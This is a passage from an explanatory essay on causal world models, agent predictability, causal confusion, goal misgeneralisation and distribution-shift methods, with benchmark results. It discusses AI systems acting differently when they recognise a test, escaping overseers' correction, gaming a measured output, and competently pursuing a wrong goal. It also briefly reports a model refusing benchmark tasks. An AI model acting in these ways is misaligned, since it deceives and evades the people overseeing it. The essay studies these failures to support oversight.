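Hobbhahn and Seiler didn't think a system needs a causal model of everything. For example, anyone who hears an alarm should be cautious whatever set it off, but what they should do next depends on whether there is a fire or an earthquake. They also worried that AI systems might pick up people's habit of seeing causes where there are none, and reason like political pundits instead of scientists. A reader suggested a system could guard against this by keeping several causal graphs and trusting the ones that predict best.

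These reasons show that causal models are useful, but a capable system might still manage without one. By 2024, AI systems could adapt to many new tasks even though nobody had designed them to reason causally.

### Recovering a model from decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that one demanding kind of robustness does require causal knowledge. Their theorem concerns regret, the utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Suppose that an agent's regret is at most δ after every intervention σ in a large set:

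$$E^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge E^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Here π_σ is the agent's policy after the intervention and π*_σ is the best one. The set of interventions includes fixing any variable, shifting its value, swapping yes for no, and random mixtures of these changes. An observer who knows the variables and the agent's utility function can then work out an approximate causal graph from the agent's decisions alone. The graph covers every variable that affects the agent's utility, including those the agent never sees. The observer can also estimate the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The errors in these probabilities are zero for a perfect agent and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

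The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with a doctor who decides whether to prescribe pain relief to patients with hidden diseases. The numbers below are invented to show the steps. The painkiller relieves 2 points of pain from disease X and 10 points from disease Y, and its side effects do 4 points of harm. The doctor must make one choice for the whole ward, and she picks the one with the greatest average benefit. We know all this, but we don't know how common the diseases are or whether one causes the other.

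Suppose someone cures the whole ward of X, and 20% of the patients still have Y. The painkiller's average benefit is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2, so the doctor withholds it. If everyone had both diseases, the benefit would be 8 and she would give it. Now we tell her that a share q of her patients come from the first group and the rest from the second. The average benefit is:

$$-2q + 8(1 - q) = 8 - 10q$$

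She stops giving the painkiller when q passes 0.8. We observe only that switch, but we can work backwards from it. If B is the unknown benefit in the group cured of X, then at the switch:

$$0.8B + 0.2 \times 8 = 0, \qquad \text{so } B = -2$$

If p is the share of that group with Y, then B = 6p − 4(1 − p). So p is 0.2, even though nobody observed the disease.

We can do the same for a ward where everyone has X, this time mixing in patients with neither disease. If the doctor switches at q = 0.4, the same reasoning gives p = 0.8. Curing X therefore reduces the share of patients with Y from 80% to 20%, so X causes Y. To test for an arrow from Y to X, we set Y and check whether the share with X changes. In larger graphs, we start with the variables that affect utility directly and work back through their causes one at a time.

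If the doctor is imperfect, our estimate of the share with Y is less precise. If she may lose up to half a point of average benefit, she could switch anywhere between q = 0.75 and q = 0.85, and our estimate would fall between 13% and 26%. Richens and Everitt show that the method can miss weak causal effects when the agent has some regret, but every arrow it finds is real.

They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate enough causal model can find a policy with low regret after any of these interventions. Knowing the model is therefore equivalent to knowing these policies. The model can also be used for any other goal that depends on the same variables, so an agent that learned it while pursuing a harmless goal has the knowledge to pursue a harmful one.

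### How much the theorem assumes

The agent in the theorem knows which intervention has taken place, as the doctor does when we describe her ward. Real systems often have a harder task, because they have to work out for themselves what has changed. The theorem shows that even the easier task requires a causal model. The harder one therefore does too, because an agent that copes without being told what has changed could also cope if it were told, by ignoring the information.

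A more restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. The painkiller relieves pain but doesn't change which disease a patient has. Classifying images fits this assumption, but steering a robot or changing a user's opinions doesn't. Most systems that could pose a long-term risk act on their surroundings, so the theorem as proved doesn't cover them. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such systems, because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

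The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could always do the same thing without learning anything. Finally, the theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the outcome varies but not its average. Such a variable doesn't affect the decisions of an agent that cares only about averages.

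The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a training method has only data that show how often a feature and a label occur together, but not which causes the other. The method can't guarantee low regret after every intervention on the two. If it could, we could infer the causal direction from the resulting policy, although the data didn't contain it. Earlier work on transportability, which studies when causal findings carry over to new settings, reached related conclusions only for methods that express their assumptions as causal graphs.

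Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right causal structure about 90% of the time. Guessing the direction of the causal arrow would succeed half the time. Instead of training agents, Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision and had a simulated agent choose at random whenever the other decision was within the permitted regret. The test shows that the method tolerates mistakes of that kind, but a trained network's mistakes may be less random.

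### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to agents that act on their surroundings. The environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and eventually get from any state to any other. A goal consists of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

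The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability, P, which is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. For n above 1, the error in the estimate P̂ is at most:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}$$

Take an action that works half the time, and an agent that is at least half as likely to succeed as the best one, so that P and δ are both 0.5. If the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the error is at most:

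$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100 \times 0.5}} = 0.1$$

With 10,001 steps, it would be at most 0.01. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough tasks.

This proof also relies on finding where the agent switches from one choice to another. For example, a robot might succeed in picking up a part 70% of the time. Its goal is to make ten attempts and achieve either "at most r successes" or "more than r successes", and its choice of action shows which it is aiming for. When r is 6, "more than 6" is more likely, with a 65% chance. When r is 7, "at most 7" is more likely, with a 62% chance. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 can infer that its success rate is between about 65% and 74%. More attempts would narrow the range. The proof needs only n goals of this kind for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at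 everything.

Rare events are a problem because the agent's error can be larger than their probability. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1%, the agent in the calculation above could have an error of 0.6 percentage points, so its policy might treat the outcome as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited skill or short tasks need not learn rare transitions. This gap matters for long-term risk because many of the outcomes that overseers most want a model to include are rare.

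They tested the method on agents trained on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. This gives some reason to expect that it can recover a good model from agents with uneven skills, at least in very small environments.

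Myopic agents, which only try to reach a goal at the next step, are an exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. This may be a drawback for MONA, the short-sighted training method described earlier. Shortening an agent's horizon removes some of its incentives to cheat, but also the guarantee that overseers could recover a world model from its policy. A language model may have learned a good deal about the world before being trained with MONA, but this theorem doesn't show how to extract that knowledge.

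### New goals require less causal knowledge than new environments

The model recovered in 2025 is causal in a narrower sense than the one recovered in 2024, because it describes the effects of the agent's actions but not necessarily how the variables within each state affect one another.

Suppose a factory robot controls a boiler with a warning light, and knows how likely each combination of pressure and light is after each of its actions. It can then plan for any goal, whether someone asks it to lower the pressure, turn off the light, or both, without knowing whether the pressure causes the light to come on or the reverse. But if an engineer disconnects the light, the robot must know which causes which to work out that the pressure will behave as before.

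Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than handling new goals. They suggest that capabilities may form a hierarchy, like Pearl's hierarchy of questions, with each capability requiring a certain amount of causal knowledge. Developers can therefore overestimate a system's robustness if they test it on many tasks in the same setting. A system could pass every test without knowing which of two variables causes the other, and this could matter as soon as something in the setting breaks.

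### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Before deploying a system, overseers usually have records of its behaviour in training and want to know what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much these records can reveal. They generously assume that the agent acts as though it had a structural causal model of the world, chooses whatever that model predicts will be best, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. They also assume that the overseers know those effects.

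In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call a tablet and an injection. In training, 40% of patients have normal blood pressure. Developers now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. Two different world models agree with everything that happened in training:

| Share of patients who recover | Tablet | Injection |
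|---|---|---|
| Training, all patients | 40% | 60% |
| Training, patients with normal blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone's blood pressure made normal, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone's blood pressure made normal, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model gives the injection, and an agent with the second gives the tablet. Nobody could distinguish the two agents using any record of their behaviour in training.

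The records do narrow the possibilities. The 40% of patients who already had normal blood pressure contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the injection's overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the second drug changed their blood pressure. Those patients could add or subtract as much as 0.6, so the overall advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. Since this range includes zero, observers can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had normal blood pressure in training, with the same recovery rates, the lowest possible advantage would be 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and observers would know that the agent would choose the injection.

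The general bound compares the worst case for one decision, d, with the best case for another, d*. Let c be what the agent observes and z the value that the intervention imposes. Three numbers from the training records matter for each decision: the share of cases in which both c and z occurred (p), the agent's average utility in those cases on a scale from 0 to 1 (m), and the share of cases in which z did not occur (r). Observers can rule out d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies:

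$$\frac{m_d\,p_d}{p_d + r_d} > \frac{m_{d^*}\,p_{d^*} + r_{d^*}}{p_{d^*} + r_{d^*}}$$

The subscripts show which decision produced the data. In the example, r is 0.6 for both treatments, because 60% of patients did not have normal blood pressure. When z was common in training, r is small and prediction is easier. When the condition fails, further analysis of the same records won't help, because some world model consistent with those records makes d* at least as good as the alternatives.

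Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, observers can't rule out any decision it might make, whatever it did in training. Data on the new patients would help somewhat, as would records from several environments.

They also consider an agent that has learned to pursue a proxy instead of the utility its designers measured. If observers know nothing about how the proxy relates to that utility, the agent's past behaviour again reveals nothing about which decision it will prefer. Observers also can't tell from behaviour whether an agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair to someone, meaning that she would have done equally well had her race or sex been different. They can only narrow down the agent's beliefs about harm. This weakens the earlier proposal to infer a recruitment system's beliefs from its behaviour, at least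 when the overseers have records from only one setting.

These results weaken the hope that careful observation will make a system predictable, but they also support causal methods. Observers lack causal information, and Bellot and colleagues show that supplying some of it gives tighter bounds, for example by assuming that nothing confounds blood pressure with recovery once we account for a third variable. They conclude that people should put more effort into designing or inferring the world models of AI systems. A sceptic could accept the theorem but be less hopeful, because the systems we most need to predict may have causal assumptions that people understand poorly compared with those of other systems.

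The bounds are consistent with the 2024 theorem, because recovering the full model requires knowing the agent's decisions under every intervention in a large set, including many that its overseers have never tried. They could ask the agent what it would do under hypothetical changes, as we did with the doctor. But if the agent recognised the questions as a test, its answers might differ from how it would act.

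### From the theorems to safety

Richens and Everitt argue that a sufficiently capable AI system must already have learned the kind of causal model that causal definitions of harm, intention and incentives require, and that people can elicit it. They regard their theorem as a reply to the common complaint that nobody can build such models. Richens and colleagues add that the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is also when reward hacking becomes more of a concern. Overseers could use the model to check an agent's plans, even in a domain that people don't understand well.

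This reply falls short for harm because the theorem recovers a causal graph with probabilities, which is enough to predict the effects of interventions but generally not to answer cross-world questions. If treatment and survival were the only variables, the two drugs with identical survival rates would give the same recovered model, although only one of them kills. The models might differ if the observer had also listed the allergy as a variable. The recovered arrows are more useful for incentive analysis, because the graphical tests don't require the functions.

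The theorems also leave open whether an agent plans with the model, since they show only that its policy contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct one. Similarly, someone could work out the length of the lunar month from a long enough tide table, though the table doesn't reason about the moon. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid stronger claims about what the agent knows. Their method recovers how the environment works, not how the agent represents it. They explain that it could recover the agent's representation instead, but only by assuming from the start that the agent has a world model and acts fairly consistently with it.

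The distinction matters a great deal for interpretability researchers, because they may be looking inside the network for a world model that has no single location. It matters less for judging how dangerous a system is, because a policy that works well after almost any change to its surroundings may be hard to stop whether or not it plans.

Real systems only partly meet the theorems' assumptions. They do well in some new conditions and badly in others, and developers seldom know which in advance. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal a less complete model, and the 20-state experiment supports the idea that average competence is enough to recover a model. But failing to recover a model doesn't show that a system lacks one. An agent might understand its environment well and still perform badly because it plans poorly, so overseers couldn't treat a failed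 extraction as evidence that a system knows too little to be dangerous.

The size of the environment is a more immediate obstacle. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, and a system of thirty on-off switches has more than a billion states. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work. They do the same for environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include almost all real ones.

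A sceptic might say that if capable agents learn causal models on their own, designers don't need causal theory. That is a reasonable objection to building causal graphs into AI systems to make them more capable. Richens and colleagues answer that agents can't avoid learning a world model, so designers may as well build systems with explicit ones, which are easier to inspect. But their theorem doesn't establish that explicit models would perform as well as implicit ones.

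Both recovery methods also take the agent's goal as given. The observer in the 2024 theorem knows the agent's utility function, and the agent in the 2025 theorem pursues whatever goal it receives. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, instead infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of its environment. An overseer who suspects that a capable system has the wrong goal, and who doesn't understand its environment well enough to model it, lacks information that both the recovery methods and inverse reinforcement learning need.

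## Do trained models mistake correlation for cause, and is that an alignment problem?

Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents doesn't show that ordinary training produces such agents. In June 2022, a group of alignment researchers argued in an online post that ordinary training may not produce them, however large the models become. They were worried about causal confusion, where a model relies on something correlated with the causally relevant variable instead of the variable itself.

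### Shorts and ice cream

A language model first learns by predicting text from a fixed collection. Training reduces its average prediction error, and a correlation can help reduce that error whether or not it reflects cause and effect.

In the post's example, a model predicts who will buy ice cream. It can see whether people wear shorts but not whether the sun is out. Among people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream in the sun and 25% buy it otherwise. If s is the share of shorts-wearers who are in the sun, the right prediction for a person in shorts is:

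$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 - s)$$

That comes to 77% in a town where 80% of shorts-wearers are in the sun, and 44.5% in a town where only 30% are. If a model can't observe the sun, no single prediction will be right in both towns.

More data won't help if it comes from the same mixture of places. If each town supplies half of the records of people in shorts, the model learns to predict about 61%, which is wrong in both towns, and a billion more records would only make that figure more precise. According to the post, developers could either match the training mixture to the place where they will use the model, or label each record with its town so that the model can learn a separate figure for each. Either way, they have to know beforehand which differences between places matter.

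The error gets worse when someone uses the prediction to choose an action. Suppose sunshine leads people both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream, but wearing shorts has no effect on whether they buy it. A shopkeeper who notices that customers in shorts buy more ice cream might give shorts away. This wouldn't increase sales, because the giveaway breaks the correlation that made shorts a useful clue.

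This is the central step of the post's argument. Developers train models to predict static data and then let them act, and the models' actions can create situations unlike anything in the data. The post predicted that models that mistake correlation for cause would fail in those situations, either through incompetence or by competently pursuing something their designers didn't want. It cited the image generator DALL-E 2 as a possible sign of the problem. When asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, DALL-E 2 made the sign red in eight of ten pictures. One prompt is weak evidence, and a model can fail to follow an unusual instruction for other reasons.

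The paper suggests that causal confusion is a bigger problem for alignment than for capability, because it is more likely to stop AI systems from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent. The paper is least certain about whether fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that follows the first, could correct what a model had already learned.

### Can a network infer the sun?

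One reader objected that a deep network can infer variables it never observes. Suppose the model also sees who wears sunscreen, and that among people in shorts, 80% of those in the sun wear it and 10% of those out of the sun do. For somebody in shorts and sunscreen, the right prediction is 88% in the sunny town and 75% in the cloudy one. This shrinks the gap between the towns from 32.5 points to 13. Better clues would shrink it further, and ordinary text contains many clues about where and when someone wrote it.

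The reader drew an analogy to Gregor Mendel, who worked out that inherited factors exist without ever seeing one. One of the post's authors replied that Mendel had to intervene to discover them. A model that only reads can guess at hidden variables, but it can't check which guess is right.

The reader seems to have the stronger argument about prediction, at least when the clues are good. But the author's point still holds for action, because several causal graphs can fit the same improved forecast and imply different effects of giving away shorts.

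Another reply was that models can learn about causes from what people have written, including that the moon causes tides and that correlation isn't causation, and that people learn most of their science this way too. Someone countered that babies constantly run experiments, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. The first commenter answered that such experiments teach basic physics, not how to disentangle three or more variables, which people often get wrong until they are taught.

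### Learning to experiment by imitation

Experiments can test part of this disagreement. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent only by having it copy an expert. In each episode, a new causal graph linked five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used what it had learned to maximize a target variable.

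In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though confounders could make the two correlate. The agent then acted for itself in graphs where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had not seen in training.

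The agent could do this because it had learned a procedure instead of a list of facts. Setting every variable once is easy to copy, and it yields the information needed for the next step. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. When its prompt included a few worked examples with explanations, the model could apply experimental strategies to new cases.

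This undermines the idea that a system must act during training to learn how to find causes. But the agent's training was passive only in that somebody else chose the actions. The data still recorded interventions and their results, unlike the records of shorts and ice cream. The agent also had to intervene for itself at the end, because observation alone wasn't enough to reveal the new links. Text on the internet includes reports of many experiments, so language models may be closer to the agent's position than to the ice cream model's.

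### Newer tests of causal reasoning

Sceptics have called language models "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements from their training text. Early benchmarks couldn't easily rule this out. CLadder, from 2023, used templated questions about a fixed set of graphs and supplied the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Newer benchmarks use only invented causal systems, so a model can't have read the answers during training.

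*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a structural causal model at random, produces data from it, and has a language model write a matching story. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation erodes the soil, and the unmeasured permeability of the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion. The language models being tested get the story and the data, and can write code to analyse them. Some questions can't be answered because the data and the causal graph don't identify the effect, and the correct response is to say so.

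Twelve models took two exams three times each. These are some of their average scores on the tasks with right-or-wrong answers:

| | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

Claude Fable 5.1 declined some tasks on the realistic exam for safety reasons, which lowered its score. For the hard exam, the researchers had removed scenes that triggered such refusals.

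Every model could reconstruct the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained something like the subsidy. A subsidy changes who irrigates for reasons unrelated to the soil, so it resembles an experiment. But it mainly provides evidence about farmers who irrigate because of it, and without further assumptions it isn't enough to identify the average effect on all farmers. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still recognised only about half of the unanswerable ones. An overseer who relies on a model's causal advice would want it to recognise when a question is unanswerable.

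*CausalDS* gives models their data, whereas *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) makes them decide what to test. A simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to produce less. The model has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. *ACED* assigns each control's causal role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses is little help. To pass, the model must explain the cause correctly and recommend a repair that achieves at least 90% of the best known repair's improvement.

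GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The researchers also recorded how far each investigation got. These are the figures for the first run of 54 cases:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% |
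| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% |
| Tried a repair that works | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Recommended a repair that works | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped early, and in some cases the correlation in the data was misleading. The two GPT models nearly always found the right control, but then failed to find the right dose or a second control that the repair needed. Models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes, which caused some of the failures. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, it passed 56% of cases instead of 41%.

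GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53% of cases. A short script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found one in 51%. Correlation is a reasonable guide to what to test first, as long as someone then runs the test. But the script's similar score gives little reason to think that even the best model is unusually skilled at causal investigation. Chen and colleagues found much higher scores in a companion test where the question named the effect of interest. Nine of 17 models, each in its best set-up, answered at least 96% of simple questions correctly.

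These results make it hard to maintain the strong claim that models only parrot causal knowledge, because the best models reasoned well about systems nobody had written about before. A weaker version of the claim survives, since models are far better at answering a well-posed causal question than at working out which question to ask. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) finds the clearest failures on counterfactual questions, where a model has to notice that a premise has changed and then reason consistently under the new one.

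### What acting changes

Copying an expert's actions can lead to an error that causal graphs explain well. Suppose doctors prescribe an antibiotic to the 10% of patients whose blood test is positive. A model trained on their notes can't see the test results, so it prescribes the drug to a random 10% of patients. In the notes, a prescription always meant a positive test, so after writing one, the model infers that the patient is infected and continues on that basis, although the probability is still 10%. The model treats its own action as an observation when it should treat it as an intervention.

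Reinforcement learning can correct this. If the model trains on what happens after its own prescriptions, it will learn that they are not evidence of infection. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* states the general point in causal notation. A model of static text learns P(X | Y), whereas a model that interacts with people needs P(X | do(A)), where A is its own action. Developers who only scale up models of static text may therefore be scaling the wrong thing.

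Since 2022, developers have added much reinforcement learning and tool use to the training on static text, so the best systems are no longer a clean test of the post's claim, which concerned static training alone. Their scores are evidence against the expectation that large models would remain badly confused, but they don't show which stage of training produced them. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues thought it unclear whether the active stage was needed at all.

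Letting an agent learn by acting doesn't fully solve this problem. An agent learns the effects of its actions in the environments where it trains, and a correlation that holds in all of them will still look reliable. Further training on new data may also replace one accidental correlation with another. Developers could let a system keep learning after deployment, but the post describes this as dangerous. If the system's own action quickly causes a catastrophe, there is no time to learn from it.

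### A failure of capability

One reader of the 2022 post thought that causal confusion had much more to do with capability than with alignment, at least for the long-term risk from very advanced systems. A stronger version of his argument is that long-term risk comes from systems that can make effective plans, which requires being right about causes. To escape correction, for example, a system would have to predict correctly what its overseers will notice and how they will respond. A system able to do that would no longer make mistakes like giving away shorts to sell more ice cream. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to fix such mistakes, because customers don't want a confused assistant. Safety researchers who work on the problem would then be doing the companies' work for them, and perhaps bringing dangerous systems closer.

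A co-author of the post accepted part of this, saying that a system with general intelligence would almost by definition not be causally confused, and that the post was about whether static training could produce such a system.

However, capabilities don't all improve together. In the *ACED* tests, GPT-6 Astra repaired 83% of systems where it had to find the one setting that reached a hidden cause, but only 6% of those with two independent causes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm without being good at everything. A system could be skilled enough to be dangerous and still be confused about something important, such as which of its actions people can reverse. Such confusion can cause serious, perhaps very serious, accidents for a while, but the sceptic can accept this and still expect the problem to shrink as systems improve.

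It is also reasonable to worry about speeding up capabilities. A system that understands causes better can foresee more of the harm its actions would do, but it also has more power to do harm. Some safety researchers therefore ask whether a project improves safety by more than it improves general ability. Teaching models to investigate causes would probably fail that standard. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark to evaluate AI systems as scientific assistants, and developers could use it to build better assistants. It is much easier to defend using causal tests to find out what a finished system is trying to do, since the tests needn't make the system better at doing it.

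### The right beliefs and the wrong goal

The sceptic's argument works for beliefs because experience corrects them. A shopkeeper who acts on the belief that wearing shorts makes people buy ice cream loses money and has a reason to reconsider. Experience doesn't correct goals in this way, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal achieves it, and learning more about the world only makes the system better at doing so.

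Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

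A made-up example shows why training couldn't prevent this. Suppose there are 10,000 training levels, each with a coin worth 1 at the end. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end of the level both earn 1 on every level, for a total of 10,000, so more training on such levels can't favour one over the other. If the designers move the coin in 200 levels, and the agent that seeks the end misses it each time, that agent earns 9,800. The difference in reward then slightly favours seeking the coin.

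The CoinRun case is mathematically similar to the shorts case, because in both a learner can't distinguish two variables that always occur together in its data. The cases differ in the effect of greater intelligence. A smarter ice cream model might infer the sun's role, whereas a smarter CoinRun agent might work out that its designers wanted the coin and still run to the end, because training gave it that tendency.

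In one group of *ACED* cases, one control raises the reported output but not the real output, which the model never sees. GPT-6 Astra found a repair that improved the real output in 78% of these cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each did so in 72%. These were among the models' best results. They suggest that capable models can often tell a measurement from the thing it measures when asked to improve the thing itself. But a model whose training rewarded the measurement won't necessarily use that understanding to improve the thing itself, and could use it to raise the reading more efficiently.

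So the capability objection holds for causal confusion about the world but not for confusion in what a system has learned to pursue. Only the second kind is clearly an alignment problem, and it may get worse as systems improve.

Dealing with this problem may not require causal models. The remedy in CoinRun is to move the coin without moving the end of the level, which is an intervention on one variable while the other is held fixed. A careful experimenter would think of that without drawing a causal graph. A graph would help more when designers have several candidate goals and need to work out which changes would distinguish them. But designers can only separate a goal from correlates they have thought of, and a system that acts in the open world has a very long list of correlates. Methods that search automatically for stable predictors are meant to shorten that list.

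Language may offer another way to separate the relevant feature from those that correlate with it. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on data in which the relevant feature was perfectly confounded with others, so behaviour alone couldn't show which one mattered. When the training data included explanations in ordinary language, the agents could still generalise correctly. Developers of language models can likewise tell a model what they want as well as rewarding it. It is hard to judge from the model's behaviour in training whether it then adopts the stated goal or only learns to describe it, because both would look the same.

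## Does research on robustness to changed data carry over to long-term risk?

Causal graphs suggest which patterns in data will last when conditions change. In the drug example, giving everybody the drug changed who received it, but not a patient's chance of recovery given her severity and treatment. More generally, the relation between an outcome and its direct causes should stay fixed when other parts of the environment change. Researchers have built several methods on this idea to protect predictive models from distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

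### The price of ignoring a good clue

Rainfall (X₁) raises the level of a river (Y), and a gauge (X₂) measures the level:

$$X_1 \to Y \to X_2$$

We want to predict the level from the other two. Rainfall has a variance of 10. The level equals the rainfall plus random variation, also with a variance of 10, and the gauge shows the level plus an error with a variance of 1. The numbers come from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, though the river doesn't. The most accurate formula is:

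$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{11} X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11} X_2$$

In a wetter place, where the first two variances are 20, the best weights are 1/21 on the rainfall and 20/21 on the gauge. Only the rule that the level equals the rainfall holds in both places. It also holds if somebody jams the gauge at a million, whereas the original formula would then predict a level of about 909,000.

But ignoring the gauge is expensive. In the first place, the formula has an average squared error of 0.9, while the rainfall rule has an average squared error of 10. If the variance of the gauge's error rises to v, the formula's average squared error becomes:

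$$\frac{10 + 100v}{121}$$

This exceeds 10 only when v is above 12. A forecaster who uses rainfall alone is therefore less accurate on every ordinary day, and more accurate only if the gauge's error variance grows more than twelvefold. The same trade-off explains much of the disappointing evidence on causal predictors.

### Invariant causal prediction

The river example assumes that we know the graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use stability to find the causes instead. If the relation between a set of variables and the outcome changes from one environment to another, that set can't be the complete set of direct causes. Their method has four steps:

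1. Collect data from at least two environments.
2. For every subset of the candidate variables, test whether the same formula, with the same spread of errors, predicts the outcome in each environment.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

If S* is the true set of direct causes, Ŝ is the reported set, and each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then:

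$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The true set of causes passes the tests with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, any variable that appears in every passing set must belong to the true set. Researchers don't need to know what differs between the environments. If nothing relevant differs, the empty set also passes, so the method identifies no causes.

The guarantee requires that no environment changes the mechanism that produces the outcome. In its basic form, it also requires that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes.

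Peters and colleagues tried the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To check a prediction that one gene affected another, they looked at a strain that lacked the first gene and that they had left out of the analysis. They counted the prediction as correct if the second gene's activity in that strain fell in the highest or lowest 1% of its usual range. Six of the eight predictions they could check were correct (75%), compared with 9.2% of random guesses. None of the four alternative methods got more than two of its top eight predictions right.

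This is good evidence that stability can reveal causes. The method is also cautious, making only eight checkable predictions from thousands of genes. When the researchers relaxed one of their thresholds, it made 21, of which nine were correct.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset quickly becomes impractical, because twenty variables have more than a million subsets. Images pose a further problem, since a single pixel is rarely a meaningful cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train a network to find stable features by itself. Let Φ be the part of the network that turns an input into features, w the final step that turns features into a prediction, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation solves:

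$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires the same final step to be the best possible in every training environment. The gauge alone fails this condition because the best multiplier for its reading is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

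$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here w is a dummy number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the network's output. The penalty is large if changing w slightly would reduce the error in some environment. Developers choose λ to balance accuracy against stability.

In the best-known test, a network must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so the network can't exceed 75% accuracy using shape alone. They then colour each digit red or green. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it predicts the label better than shape does, but in the test environment it matches only 10% of the time.

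| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
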